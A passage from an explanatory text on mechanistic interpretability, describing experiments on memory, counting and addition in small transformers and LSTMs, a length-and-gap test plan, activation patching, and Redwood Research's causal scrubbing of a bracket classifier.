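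Weiss and colleagues compared their search with random sampling on two networks trained on brackets nested up to 11 deep. Within 400 seconds, their search produced automata that handled nesting to depth 8 and agreed with the networks on 99.98 percent of the training strings. With random sampling, the automata handled nesting only to depths 2 and 3, and agreed on 87 and 94 percent of the strings. Random strings rarely nest deeply, for much the same reason that they rarely contain long gaps.

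On simpler tasks, the method often recovered the whole procedure. Weiss and colleagues trained 54 networks on small, randomly generated automata, and for 36 of them the method extracted an automaton equivalent to the one that had generated the training data. It did much worse on the email network that accepted `25.net` despite its perfect test score. After about three minutes, it produced a candidate automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe what this network had learned. They also found simple strings that many other networks misclassified despite perfect training and test accuracy.

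A finished extraction doesn't prove that the automaton matches the network, because the automaton and the map of hidden states can agree with each other while both differ from the network. In one experiment, the method stopped with a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

### Older experiments on memory and counting

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, trained networks on a task very close to the ten-token example. Each string had 512 symbols, alternating between an instruction ("write", "read" or "ignore") and a bit. After each "read", the network had to give the bit that followed the most recent "write". In the training data, 80 percent of instructions were "ignore", and the rest were split equally between "write" and "read".

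The tests kept the total length at 512 but changed the share of "ignore" instructions to 98 percent for sparse strings and 10 percent for dense ones. Long gaps between writes are much more common in the sparse strings than in training. The chance that 100 instructions in a row contain no write is about 37 percent in the sparse strings, compared with about 0.003 percent at the training rates.

A one-layer LSTM made no errors in any of 100 training runs. Transformers trained on 20 times as much data could look perfect on new strings similar to the training strings, but made occasional errors on both sparse and dense strings. Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers with various designs and settings. Only training on sparse and dense strings came close to eliminating the errors, and even then just 6 of 25 runs had none.

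Liu and colleagues found that a short memory, an obvious hypothesis for the errors on sparse strings, didn't fit the results. It predicts near-random answers on sparse strings, but the transformers were mostly right. It also predicts no errors on dense strings, where the last write is nearby, but the transformers made some there too. If the researchers had tested only long gaps, they would have had much less reason to look for another explanation.

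Alternatively, attention may become diluted as sequences get longer. Suppose an attention head can give the right position at most 100 times as much weight as any other position. With ten positions, the right one gets at most 92 percent of the attention. With 1,000 positions, it gets at most 9 percent. A head can also attend strongly to the wrong write, which could explain errors at short gaps. Liu and colleagues found some evidence for this in transformers they had trained to focus their attention more sharply, but they didn't establish how much each problem contributed.

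LSTMs have their own limits. In *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (2022), El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde trained very small recurrent networks to judge after every bracket whether the string so far was complete. The depth never fell below zero in these strings, so the networks only had to count. They trained the networks on strings of 2 to 50 symbols and scored a string as correct only if every judgement was right.

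| Network type | Accuracy, 2 to 50 symbols | Accuracy, 52 to 100 symbols | Average position of first error, 1,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | 100% | 917 |
| GRU, a simpler gated network | 100% | 92.5% | 473 |
| ReLU, a network without gates | 97.5% | 74.2% | 872 |

Each row averages ten networks, and the first column uses strings held out from training. None of the LSTMs got any string of 1,000 symbols completely right, although a test at twice the training length would have suggested that they had learned to count. Only one of the 30 networks, a ReLU network, got any of the 1,000-symbol strings right, and it got 4 percent of them.

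To find out how the counting failed, El-Naggar and colleagues made strings of 2,000 symbols by repeating a block of j opening brackets followed by j closing ones. Changing j changes the depth but not the total length. With j = 500, the depth returns to zero at symbol 1,000, and most LSTMs made their first mistake shortly before that, apparently because their count had reached zero too early. Most GRUs failed soon after the closing brackets began.

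LSTMs and GRUs stayed accurate for longer on strings with shallow nesting. This is evidence against a fixed error per bracket, because the total error would then depend only on how many brackets the network had read. A slow leak in the count fits better, since it would remove more from a large count than from a small one. An LSTM can avoid leaks only if training pushes some of its gates to their extreme values, and El-Naggar and colleagues found that this had happened in few networks.

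### State tracking and counting in 2026

More recent work suggests that transformers may learn separate procedures for different lengths. In *On the “Induction Bias” in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) studied state tracking, or keeping a value up to date as a sequence goes on. In their main task, a network had to add a sequence of numbers and give the remainder after dividing by m. They measured the fewest training examples a network needed, using over 190,000 training runs.

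They then compared learning each length separately with learning all lengths together:

sharing factor = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint

Here Nₙ is the number of examples needed to learn length n alone, and N_joint is the number needed to learn every length from 2 to L with one network. If one mechanism works for all lengths, examples of one length help with the others and the factor is well above 1. For remainders after division by 5, with L = 10 and only the final answer as a training signal, the factor was 21 for an LSTM, 35 for another type of recurrent network and 0.82 for a transformer. When the transformer learned to write out the running totals before answering, the factor fell to 0.28, so learning the lengths together took more examples than learning them separately.

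The factor is indirect evidence about mechanisms, because it is based on counts of training examples, not on the network's internal values. The networks were also small, and each learned only one task. Still, the result is a good reason to test a hypothesis about a transformer at every sequence length used in training. Evidence that the transformer uses a procedure on strings of eight numbers may not apply to strings of nine.

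Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested networks on sequences twice as long as the longest in training, with scores scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. No transformer scored above 0.04, not even those that had learned the task at training lengths. LSTMs that had received the correct running total after every number in training scored 1.00 in most settings. LSTMs trained only on final answers were less predictable. When the task was to tell odd sums from even ones, they scored 1.00 after training on up to 5, 10 or 20 numbers, but 0.02 after training on up to 30.

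Large language models also fail at simple tracking once a sequence is long enough. Dai and Fan (2026), in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, asked 126 model variants to count repeated symbols, such as letter a's separated by commas, without using tools. The first lists had about 32 items. For each target length, a model counted the items in 16 lists whose lengths varied randomly within 20 percent of the target. If its average error was below 5 percent of the target length, the next lists were longer. If not, the procedure searched between the longest target passed and the shortest target failed.

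Every model failed on sequences far shorter than its maximum input length. The models typically counted exactly up to some point, then suddenly gave answers that were far off, often round numbers such as 500. Gemma 3 27B made its first error at 27 items, then repeatedly answered 60 and later 100. Changing the repeated character or the separator changed the length at which several models began to fail. Reasoning versions often generated several times as much text before answering, with little or no gain.

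The models fail suddenly, whereas drift would usually produce errors that grow gradually with length. Dai and Fan therefore infer that models count with a limited supply of internal states and guess when these run out. Their evidence from inside two open models supports this, but it doesn't show that every model works the same way. The exact limits will date quickly, because newer models in the study, which appeared in May 2026, often counted further than older ones. A model that can run code could avoid the problem by writing a program to count.

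### A network that changes task with length

A network can also switch to a different procedure on longer inputs. *Capture the flag mechanistic interpretability challenges* includes a puzzle by Acelas that demonstrates this. He trained a three-layer transformer on inputs of two lengths. On short inputs of nine tokens, it adds two binary numbers of one or two digits. On long inputs of 24 tokens, the numbers have up to seven digits, and the network performs a different but related task, which he kept secret. The network is over 99.9 percent accurate on test data that includes both lengths.

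There are only 20 possible short problems, four with one-digit numbers and 16 with two-digit numbers. A researcher could run all of them, find that the network adds correctly every time, and still be wrong about most of the 21,844 long problems. The automaton bound doesn't help, because a machine that counts tokens and switches procedures late in the input needs enough states to count that far.

Running a few long inputs would reveal the switch, but Acelas forbids this, along with calculating by hand what the network would do on them. Participants can run only short inputs, and must predict the network's behaviour on long ones from its learned weights, which they receive in full, including the position values for long inputs. The rule is artificial, but researchers face a similar problem whenever the inputs they care about are too long or take too much compute to run.

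### A test plan by length and gap

The following plan works for any task in which a network has to carry information along a sequence:

1. Define the gap for the task. In the memory task, it runs from the last write to the end. For brackets, it runs from an opening bracket to its partner, and in long additions it is the number of columns a carry has to cross. List anything else that could reach a limit, such as nesting depth.
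2. Run every string up to the longest length that is practical, and note that length.
3. At each training length, generate equal numbers of strings for every gap, instead of letting chance choose the gaps. Include every possible answer, so that a default answer can't pass unnoticed.
4. Repeat this at about 2, 10 and 20 times the longest training length, with both short and long gaps at each.
5. Use about 60 different strings for each combination of length and gap. If the network fails on 5 percent of such strings, 59 random ones give a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure. Vary the symbols that shouldn't matter, because repeating an identical string usually gives the same answer.
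6. Record the hypothesis's prediction for each combination before running the network.
7. If one gap passes and a longer one fails, test the gap halfway between them, and keep halving until the limit is clear. Do the same for total length.

For the ten-token network, the results after a written 1 would be:

| Total length | Gap 0 | Gap 9 | Gap 10 | Gap 40 | Gap 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | right | right | impossible | impossible | impossible |
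| 50 | right | right | wrong | wrong | impossible |
| 1,000 | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The failures begin at the same gap in every row that is long enough, so the cause is the gap and not the total length. Other patterns suggest other causes:

| Where the network fails | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond a certain gap, at any total length | Limited memory | Find the exact gap |
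| Beyond a certain total length, at any gap | Position limit or a change of procedure | Add ignored symbols at the start |
| After many updates, with errors that grow gradually | Drift | Compare strings of equal length with many and few updates |
| Above a certain depth or count | Saturation | Change the depth but keep the length the same |
| Occasionally, even at short gaps | Confusion between similar symbols | Change the number of recent writes |

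These are starting points, because one pattern can have several causes. Diluted attention, for example, can also look like a limit on total length. The halving in step 7 assumes that a network that fails at one gap also fails at all longer ones. That holds for the ten-token network but not for the flip-flop transformers, whose errors were scattered. If a network fails at some gaps but succeeds at longer ones, the researcher should test every gap in the range and report a failure rate for each.

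## Predicting a network's mistakes: the case of addition

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, studied a small network that adds five-digit numbers. The network handles a carry that crosses one column but has trouble when a carry has to cross two or more. Their account of the network's procedure explains this difficulty, so the case shows how strongly a predicted mistake can support a mechanistic hypothesis.

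### How the network adds

The network is a transformer with one layer and three attention heads. Given a question such as `54321+77779=`, it writes a six-digit answer, leftmost digit first. People usually add from the right, because each column may need a carry from the one to its right. The network has to produce the leftmost digit before any of the others.

According to Quirke and Barez, it computes each answer digit separately, using that digit's own column and the two columns to its right:

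1. One head adds the two digits in the digit's own column and keeps only the last digit of the result, so 7 + 8 gives 5.
2. Another head sorts the next column to the right into one of three types. The column makes a carry (its digits sum to ten or more), sums to exactly nine, or does neither.
3. The remaining head checks whether the column after that makes a carry.
4. The rest of the layer combines the three results. It adds 1 if the next column makes a carry, or if the next column sums to nine and the one after it makes a carry.

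Columns whose digits sum to nine need special treatment because they produce a carry only when they receive one. In 45 + 55, the ones column produces a carry, which raises the tens column from nine to ten and so produces a carry into the hundreds.

The evidence for the first step is good. Quirke and Barez replaced each head's output with its average and measured the loss, which is high when the network gives the right digit a low probability. On sums that need no carries, the loss rose from 0.05 to 3.7 without the own-column head, but only to 0.08 without either of the others. The evidence for the last step is weaker. The three heads can produce 2 × 3 × 10 = 60 combinations of results, and Quirke and Barez suggest that the rest of the layer has memorised the right digit for each, but they say they haven't shown this experimentally.

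The procedure can be run by hand on 77778 + 22222, where the columns sum to 9, 9, 9, 9 and 10 from left to right:

| Answer digit | Own column | Next column | Column after that | Procedure's digit | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundred-thousands | none | 9 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Ten-thousands | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Thousands | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 9 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | 10 | none | 0 | 0 |
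| Ones | 10 | none | none | 0 | 0 |

The procedure gives 099000 instead of 100000. The carry from the ones column reaches the tens and hundreds, but the thousands digit depends on three columns that all sum to nine, so none of them makes a carry. The prediction for the first two digits is less certain because the network uses a variation of the procedure there, and Quirke and Barez didn't work out its details.

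### How often the procedure should fail

Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 sum to ten or more and ten sum to exactly nine. In a random sum, a column therefore makes a carry with probability 0.45 and sums to nine with probability 0.1. The procedure fails whenever a column that makes a carry has two nines immediately to its left. In a five-digit sum, the carry can start in the ones, tens or hundreds column. No two of these failures can happen in the same sum, because one column would have to make a carry and also sum to nine. The probabilities therefore add up exactly:

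failure rate = 3 × 0.45 × 0.1² = 1.35 percent

The same reasoning gives the failure rate for procedures that use more or fewer columns:

| Columns used to the right | Sums that fail | Expected failures per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any sum with a carry | 949,672 |
| 1 | A carry crosses at least one nine | 173,925 |
| 2 | A carry crosses at least two nines | 13,500 |
| 3 | A carry crosses at least three nines | 900 |
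| 4 | A carry crosses four nines | 45 |
| 5 | None | 0 |

The rates differ enough that counting mistakes can identify the number of columns. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, report 12,621 mistakes in a million questions for a five-digit network with one layer and three heads. That is 1.26 percent, which is close to the rate for two columns and far from the others.

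The network made 879 fewer errors than the 13,500 predicted. If the million questions were random, chance should account for a difference of only about 230, so the network must correctly answer some questions that the two-column procedure gets wrong. The follow-up doesn't state whether the questions were random or included extra cascades (carries that cross several columns). With extra cascades, the procedure would have failed more than 1.35 percent of the time, and the gap would be larger.

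The count is also evidence about the first two digits. If the network always got those right, only the thousands digit could be wrong, and the failure rate would be 0.45 percent. So the unexplained variation for the leading digits probably has much the same limit.

The follow-up also contains an example that doesn't fit the two-column procedure. Quirke and colleagues write that the original network answers 555 + 446 with 0901 instead of 1001. The two-column procedure gives 0001, while a procedure that uses one column to the right gives 0901. But the one-column procedure would fail on 17 percent of sums, about 14 times the measured rate. If 0901 is a recorded output, the network doesn't consistently follow either procedure. It seems more likely that the example was meant only to illustrate the problem.

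### How the prediction was tested

Quirke and Barez report that the network had low loss on sums like 45 + 55, where a carry passes through one column whose digits sum to 9, and high loss on sums like 445 + 555, where it passes through two. They also wrote more than 100 test questions by hand, including cascades such as 123 + 877 and 81818 + 18182, and kept them out of training. They don't report what share of the cascades the network got wrong, or which wrong answers it gave.

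The paper's figures for final training loss seem to contradict the prediction, because the loss is lowest for questions in which a carry crosses a nine. Quirke and Barez say their figures by question type are not very informative, because the types differ so much in frequency. This type also mixes carries that cross one nine, which the network should handle, with cascades, which it should get wrong.

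The paper's claim that analysis predicted the failure and experiments then confirmed it is partly true. While working out the procedure, Quirke and Barez used the observation that the loss on sums with carries across nines was unusually erratic during training, so the failure wasn't an entirely independent test of the procedure. A second network provides more independent evidence. They trained it from a different random start, with a different training method and a slightly different answer format, and it also handled a single nine but not a cascade.

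Rarity in the training data doesn't seem to explain the errors on cascades, though a network may do badly on any kind of question it rarely sees. Quirke and Barez had already added extra cascades to the training data, and in the follow-up, increasing their frequency made training faster without reducing the final loss. Giving a one-layer network four or five heads instead of three didn't help either. The smallest design that greatly reduced the loss had two layers and three heads. This pattern is consistent with a limit on how much the network can compute before it has to write each digit.

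### Which other procedures would fail on the same sums

The failures count against correct addition, but several other procedures predict nearly the same ones:

| Procedure | 45 + 55 | 77778 + 22222 | 77777 + 22222 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses two columns, as Quirke and Barez describe | right | 099000 | right |
| Uses two columns, but picks at random when both sum to nine | right | often wrong | often wrong |
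| Treats the two columns as one number and compares it with 100 | right | 099000 | right |
| Uses one column | 000000 | 099900 | right |
| Adds correctly | right | right | right |

The overall error rate barely separates the random-choice rival from the procedure that Quirke and Barez describe. The rival would fail on about 1.45 percent of random five-digit sums, compared with 1.35 percent for the described procedure. They differ on sums like 77777 + 22222, where every column sums to nine and no carry arrives. The described procedure always gets these right, while the rival often adds a carry that isn't there. Testing only sums that contain a cascade would miss this difference, because both procedures make mistakes on them.

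The described procedure and the one that compares a number with 100 give the same answers to all ten billion questions, so no input can distinguish them. Suppose the next column sums to a and the column after it sums to b. The second procedure computes 10a + b and adds a carry if the result is at least 100. That happens exactly when a is ten or more, or when a is nine and b is ten or more, which is the condition in step 4 above. To tell the procedures apart, a researcher would have to find out whether the network represents "sums to nine" as a separate category or only tracks a combined total.

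The confirmed failures therefore support the claim that each answer digit depends on two columns to its right, but not the more detailed claims about what each head does or about a table of 60 combinations. Those rest on the experiments inside the network. Recording the wrong answers would have made the test stronger, because the procedure predicts a specific wrong answer for 77778 + 22222, namely 099000.

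### Adding a third category

Quirke and colleagues then trained networks that handle long cascades. They trained 46, most with two or three layers, on addition, subtraction or both, using problems with 5 to 15 digits. Twenty-nine of the 46 networks made fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions.

The new procedure gives each column one of three values. The value is 1 if the column definitely makes a carry, 0 if it definitely doesn't, and U, for uncertain, if it sums to nine. A simple rule combines a column's value X with the value Y of the column to its right:

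combined value = Y if X is U, and X otherwise

For 77778 + 22222, the values from left to right are U, U, U, U and 1. Each U takes the value to its right, so the combined value is 1 and the first digit of the answer is 1. The ones column can never be uncertain, because no carry can arrive from its right, so the combined value is always 0 or 1, however many columns sum to nine. The one-layer network already distinguished columns that sum to nine, but it could apply this rule only once per digit, whereas the larger networks can pass an unresolved U along.

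Subtraction works the same way with borrows. A column definitely needs a borrow if its top digit is smaller than its bottom digit, and may need one if the two are equal. In 4221 − 1222 = 2999, the ones column needs a borrow, which crosses two columns of equal digits. For random digits, these cases again have probabilities 0.45 and 0.1, so long borrows are as rare as long carries. Most networks trained only on subtraction fell short of 99.999 percent accuracy. Many that learned both operations reached it, including some that started from the weights of a network that could already add.

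High accuracy on random sums is weaker evidence for long numbers than for short ones. A procedure that uses only m columns to the right of each digit fails on about (n − m) × 0.45 × 0.1^m of random n-digit sums when m is at least two. With five digits, a four-column limit would cause about 45 mistakes per million sums, so a million sums without a mistake rules it out. With 15 digits, a six-column limit would cause only about four, and the network would still be more than 99.999 percent accurate. Sums chosen to carry across many columns are a much better test. Quirke and colleagues give 555555555 + 444444448 as a sum that their networks solve, and its carry crosses eight columns that each add up to nine.

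An earlier version of their results also lists a 14-digit network that made 199 mistakes in a million questions. A strict four-column limit would produce about 450 mistakes, and a five-column limit about 41. If the questions were random, this network had no single sharp limit, so a researcher would need to measure its failure rate separately for each cascade length.

The accurate networks make almost no mistakes that a hypothesis could predict, so Quirke and colleagues relied on experiments inside them. In four networks, they copied internal values from one sum into another to change only the carry that decided a particular answer digit. That digit changed and the others stayed the same. In a five-digit network, they kept 48 of 152 components and replaced the rest with averages. The network retained 94 percent of its original accuracy, but none when they kept a random set of 48 components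 instead. In a harsher test that used replacement values from other sums, the network retained 62 percent with the chosen components.

These experiments are stronger evidence for a shared procedure than for any one layout. All 27 accurate networks that could add contained the same set of steps, but in different heads. Some networks also computed a plain carry-or-no-carry value, which the three-way value makes unnecessary. The written procedure settles every carry by the equals sign, but the networks settled longer carries a few symbols later.

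Quirke and colleagues also describe hypotheses they gave up. One was that the network computes the full sum of every column and passes the exact totals along, so that all the answer digits are ready at once. They liked it because it was compact and elegant, but experiments showed that the network still computed the digits one at a time. They concluded that the idea had reflected their own taste in code.

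### One-column lookahead in large language models

Large language models also write sums from left to right. *The Lookahead Limitation*, by Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, proposes that the models use only one column to the right of the digit they are writing, and that they pick one of the two possible carries at random if that column leaves the carry uncertain. The paper tests this on Mistral 7B, Llama 3 and two sizes of Gemma 2, all open models from 2023 and 2024. The models had to answer prompts such as "147 + 255 =" without writing out any steps.

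For two numbers, the rule struggles only when the next column sums to nine. Baeumel and colleagues count 19 possible column sums, from 0 to 18, and assume that the rule is right on 18 of them and half right on the other:

(18 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 19 = 97.4 percent

This calculation treats all 19 sums as equally likely, but nine is the most common, with ten of the 100 digit pairs, while only one pair sums to 18. With random digits, the rule is right 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 95 percent of the time. Always assuming that no carry arrives is right 95.5 percent of the time, the most any strict one-column rule can achieve on three-digit numbers. Mistral got the first digit right on 94.0 percent of 5,000 sums and the smaller Gemma on 92.2 percent, which are both possible under the rule. The larger Gemma got 98.8 percent, which is too high for any strict one-column rule.

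A more detailed test gives the same result. Baeumel and colleagues built sets of 100 sums with different patterns of carries. When one column was enough to determine the first digit, Mistral and both Gemma models were right 96 to 100 percent of the time. They did worse when the tens column summed to nine:

| Model | Tens sum to nine and a carry arrives, as in 246 + 155 | Tens sum to nine and no carry arrives, as in 256 + 142 | Total |
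|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 77% | 71% | 148% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 68% | 75% | 143% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94% | 80% | 174% |
| Strict one-column rule | p | 100% − p | 100% |

The hypothesis correctly predicts which sums are hard, but not how often the models get them right. Without information from the ones column, a model can't tell sums that need a carry from sums that don't. If it adds a carry in a share p of cases, it gets p of the first kind right and 100% − p of the second, so the two accuracies add up to about 100 percent. For all three models they add up to far more, so the models must be using some information from the ones column. Baeumel and colleagues also tried to read the ones digit of the answer from the models' internal values while the models were writing the hundreds digit. They were right less than 24 percent of the time, which they took as evidence that the models disregard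 the ones column. But guessing would be right about 10 percent of the time, so the internal values may still contain weak information about the ones digit.

Adding more numbers makes the carry uncertain more often. With four numbers, a column can receive a carry of up to 3, so the next carry is uncertain whenever the column sum ends in 7, 8 or 9. Baeumel and colleagues predicted that accuracy on the first digit would be 87.8 percent for four numbers, 66.4 percent for eight and 55.5 percent for ten. They found that accuracy fell roughly as predicted, but was somewhat lower than predicted for eight to ten numbers.

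This is an impressive match, but much of the predicted decline comes from the assumption that the models choose at random. With four random numbers, a column sum that ends in 9 gets a carry of at least 1 about 93 percent of the time. One that ends in 7 needs a carry of 3 to affect the next digit, and that happens only 2 percent of the time. A one-column rule that always picked the more likely option would be right on about 95 percent of four-number sums. So limited lookahead alone doesn't explain the decline. The models must also be choosing badly in the uncertain cases or making other mistakes.

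Llama 3 writes up to three digits as a single symbol, and it got nearly every three-digit sum right. Baeumel and colleagues therefore gave it six-digit sums, which it has to write in two parts. Its accuracy on the thousands digit, the last digit of the first part, dropped sharply when a carry from the tens had to pass through a nine in the hundreds. In the 70B version, accuracy on that digit was 79 percent with no carries, 67 percent with a carry directly from the hundreds, and 48 percent with a carry through a nine. This order fits the hypothesis, but the 70B version also got each digit wrong in 21 to 30 percent of sums with no carries, so lookahead can explain only some of its mistakes.

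Baeumel and colleagues also changed values inside the larger Gemma model. While the model was answering 347 + 231, they gave neurons associated with the tens digit the values those neurons have for 347 + 482, where the tens column produces a carry. Across 200 such examples, the probability of the original hundreds digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of the next digit up rose by 48.8. This is good evidence that the model uses the tens column when it writes the hundreds digit. The experiment doesn't test whether the ones column also influences the hundreds digit.

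The wrong answers suggest a rival explanation, that the model also has a rough estimate of the total. When a model gets the first digit of 246 + 155 = 401 wrong, it tends to write 391. A procedure that computed each digit separately, like the one in the small addition network, would write 301. For 256 + 142 = 398, the typical mistake is 400, while the digit-by-digit procedure would write 498. Both of the model's wrong answers are close to the right one, which a rough estimate would explain. Quirke and colleagues mention an analysis of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found that the model combines lookup tables with estimates of magnitude.

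A network that roughly estimates the total would fail on many of the same sums, because the total is always close to a multiple of 100 when the tens digits sum to nine. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could keep the sum of the tens digits at nine and vary only the ones digits. The one-column rule predicts the same error rate on the first digit of 240 + 150 = 390 and 244 + 155 = 399, because it doesn't use the ones column. If the network is estimating the total, it should make more errors on 399, which is only 1 away from 400.

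## Checking the inside of the network as well

Two of the addition procedures above give the same answer to every sum, so no choice of questions can distinguish them. Bracket checking has similar pairs. One program can track the depth from the left, while another tracks it from the right, adding 1 for each `)` and subtracting 1 for each `(`. Both programs give the same answer for every string.

An intervention can separate them. Suppose a network stores a running count at each symbol, and a researcher doesn't know in which direction it counts. At the third symbol, the two programs would store these counts:

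| String | Counting from the left | Counting from the right |
|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | 1 | 2 |
| `((()))` | 3 | 2 |

The researcher runs the network on `(()())` but replaces the count at the third symbol with the one from `((()))`. If the network counts from the left, this changes the count from 1 to 3, so the final count is 2 instead of 0 and the answer changes to "no". If it counts from the right, both counts are 2, so the answer stays "yes".

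### Activation patching

Activation patching applies this kind of replacement to one place in a network after another:

1. Run the network on a clean input that it handles correctly, and record its internal values.
2. Run it on a corrupted input, which differs from the clean one enough to change the answer.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but replace one internal value with the value from the clean run.
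4. Check whether the original answer returns, then try the next place.

If the answer returns, the information at that place was sufficient to restore it, given the rest of the run. A researcher can also damage a value during a clean run to see whether the answer depends on it. The two tests can give different results. If two attention heads carry the same information, damaging either one alone may change nothing, even though the network uses both.

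In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) ran both tests to distinguish the information a network contains from the information it uses. They trained two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, on strings with 20 to 40 types of bracket. The networks had to choose the closing bracket that matches the most recent unclosed opening bracket. After `([{`, for example, the right closing bracket is `}`.

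Sharma and colleagues trained probes, which are simple models that predict a property of the input from a network's internal values. The probes could partly recover the nesting depth, and on the harder versions of the task their predictions had a correlation of about 0.67 with the true depth. But when the researchers removed the directions the probes used, the networks' accuracy didn't fall. Someone with only the probe results could easily have concluded that these networks choose brackets by tracking depth.

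Blocking attention had a much larger effect. In the second layer, the head at a closing bracket puts nearly all its attention on the matching opening bracket. When Sharma and colleagues blocked that one connection, accuracy on pairs at least ten symbols apart fell by 96.7 percentage points. Blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4 points. Patching supported this result. Inserting clean values just after the second layer's attention step restored the right answer every time, while inserting them before it never did.

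This is strong evidence that the networks find the matching bracket through that connection. The evidence that they don't use depth is weaker. Other interventions in the same paper indicate that the depth and distance directions help determine where the second-layer head attends. A network may also store depth in a form that a simple probe misses, so removing the probe's directions could leave some of the information behind.

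The result may not carry over to other bracket tasks either. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026) found the opposite in networks trained on counter languages, whose strings a program can check by counting. Removing the direction that encoded depth reduced accuracy to nearly zero. The tasks could explain the difference, since depth determines whether a closing bracket is allowed when there is only one type, but a network with 20 types must also work out which bracket to close.

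The same test can give different results for networks with the same design and task. In a small experiment with English-like sentences, Sharma and colleagues trained four transformers to match a verb to its subject, and all four were over 99 percent accurate. Blocking the connection from the verb to the subject reduced three to chance accuracy, but not the fourth, which had presumably learned another way to pass on the information.

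### How causal scrubbing works

Patching usually tests one place at a time, but a mechanistic hypothesis often describes many parts working together. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced a way to test all of them at once. The method starts from the idea that a hypothesis implies which internal values are interchangeable. If a head only checks whether a string has as many opening brackets as closing ones, its output on one such string should work just as well in a run on any other such string.

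The method has six steps:

1. State which property of the input each important part of the network computes, and which parts don't matter.
2. Pick a reference input and note its correct answer.
3. For each important part, pick a random input that matches the reference on the claimed property. Take the part's output from a run on that input.
4. For the parts that don't matter, take the outputs from a run on any random input.
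5. If the hypothesis also covers where a part gets its information, make the same kind of swap one stage earlier, and continue back to the input.
6. Combine all these values in one run and measure the loss against the reference's correct answer. Repeat with many references and average the results.

The score shows how much of the network's performance survives the swaps:

loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_original)

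L_original is the loss of the unchanged network, L_scrubbed is its loss after the swaps, and L_random is its loss when the correct answers are shuffled among the inputs. A score of 100 percent means the swaps left the average loss unchanged, and a score of 0 percent means the scrubbed network did as badly as if its answers were unrelated to the inputs.

A hypothesis can get a high score without explaining anything. One example is the claim that the network's final output depends on whether the string is balanced, with nothing said about the steps before it. This claim permits swapping the final outputs of two balanced strings or of two unbalanced ones. Those swaps leave the average loss unchanged, so the claim scores 100 percent, but it is just the empty hypothesis again. A useful hypothesis has to permit swaps further inside the network.

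Causal scrubbing also needs suitable inputs to swap. If inputs are interchangeable under a hypothesis only when they share a certain property, and only one input in the data has that property, the method can't test the claim.

### Redwood's bracket classifier

Redwood Research applied the method to a transformer with three layers of two heads each, which classified strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. It was 99.99 percent accurate on random strings. Earlier work on the network had suggested that it effectively counts from the right:

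- A head in the first layer works out, for each position, what share of the brackets from there to the end are opening ones.
- Two heads in later layers, here called the count heads, check that this share is exactly half for the whole string. That means the string has equal numbers of each bracket.
- Another head in the last layer, here called the depth head, checks that the share never goes above half at any position. In a string with equal counts, this is the same as checking that the depth never falls below zero.

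The unchanged network had a loss of 0.0003 on random strings, and shuffling the correct answers raised it to 4.30. The team then scrubbed the network under increasingly detailed hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| The count heads check only for equal counts, and the depth head checks the depth | 88% |
| The count heads also check that the string starts with `(` | 93% |
| As in the row above, and the count heads get this information from the first-layer head | 88% |
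| As in the 93% row, and the depth head combines separate checks from every position | 77% |
| The same, with a correction for imprecise attention in the first layer | 84% |
| The detailed accounts of the count heads and the depth head together | 72% |

The improvement from 88 to 93 percent came from accounting for the network's check of the first symbol. This check seems unnecessary because a string that starts with `)` always fails one of the other tests. Take the balanced string `(())` as the reference. The first hypothesis allows the count heads' output on this string to be replaced with their output on `)(()`, which also has two of each bracket. But the replacement output also indicates that the string starts with `)`, so the scrubbed network tends to return "no". When the team allowed swaps only between strings that also had the same first symbol, the average loss on balanced references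 fell from 1.31 to 0.65.

The researchers admitted that the 88 percent result alone would not have shown them that the hypothesis needed this refinement. They had already suspected a missing check from an earlier look at the heads' outputs, but confirmed it only by comparing the two scores. They expected all their claims to have this problem to some degree, because a hypothesis that replaces the true property with one that usually accompanies it has only a slightly lower average score.

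The drop to 77 percent shows how small inaccuracies can add up. Under that hypothesis, the depth head receives information about each position from a different string, so a single false alarm at any of up to 40 positions can turn a "yes" into a "no". If each swapped value had a 3 percent chance of containing a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm across 40 positions would be 1 − 0.97⁴⁰, or about 70 percent. A hypothesis that is nearly right at every position could therefore score badly.

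Scores can also rise for bad reasons. The team made the 77 percent hypothesis more specific by splitting each position's information into pieces and taking each piece from a different string, and the score rose to 84 percent. A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, so it should normally score lower. The score rose here because the extra mixing diluted the false alarms. The researchers didn't accept the higher score, and suggested letting an adversary require the pieces to come from the same string whenever the hypothesis allows it.

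### What the percentages mean

One of the researchers later pointed out that the final scrubbed network, with 72 percent of the loss recovered, did worse than a constant guess, and conceded that they should probably have included this comparison. About 26 percent of the strings were balanced. A program that ignores its input and always gives a 26 percent chance of "balanced" has a loss of

−0.26 × ln 0.26 − 0.74 × ln 0.74 ≈ 0.57

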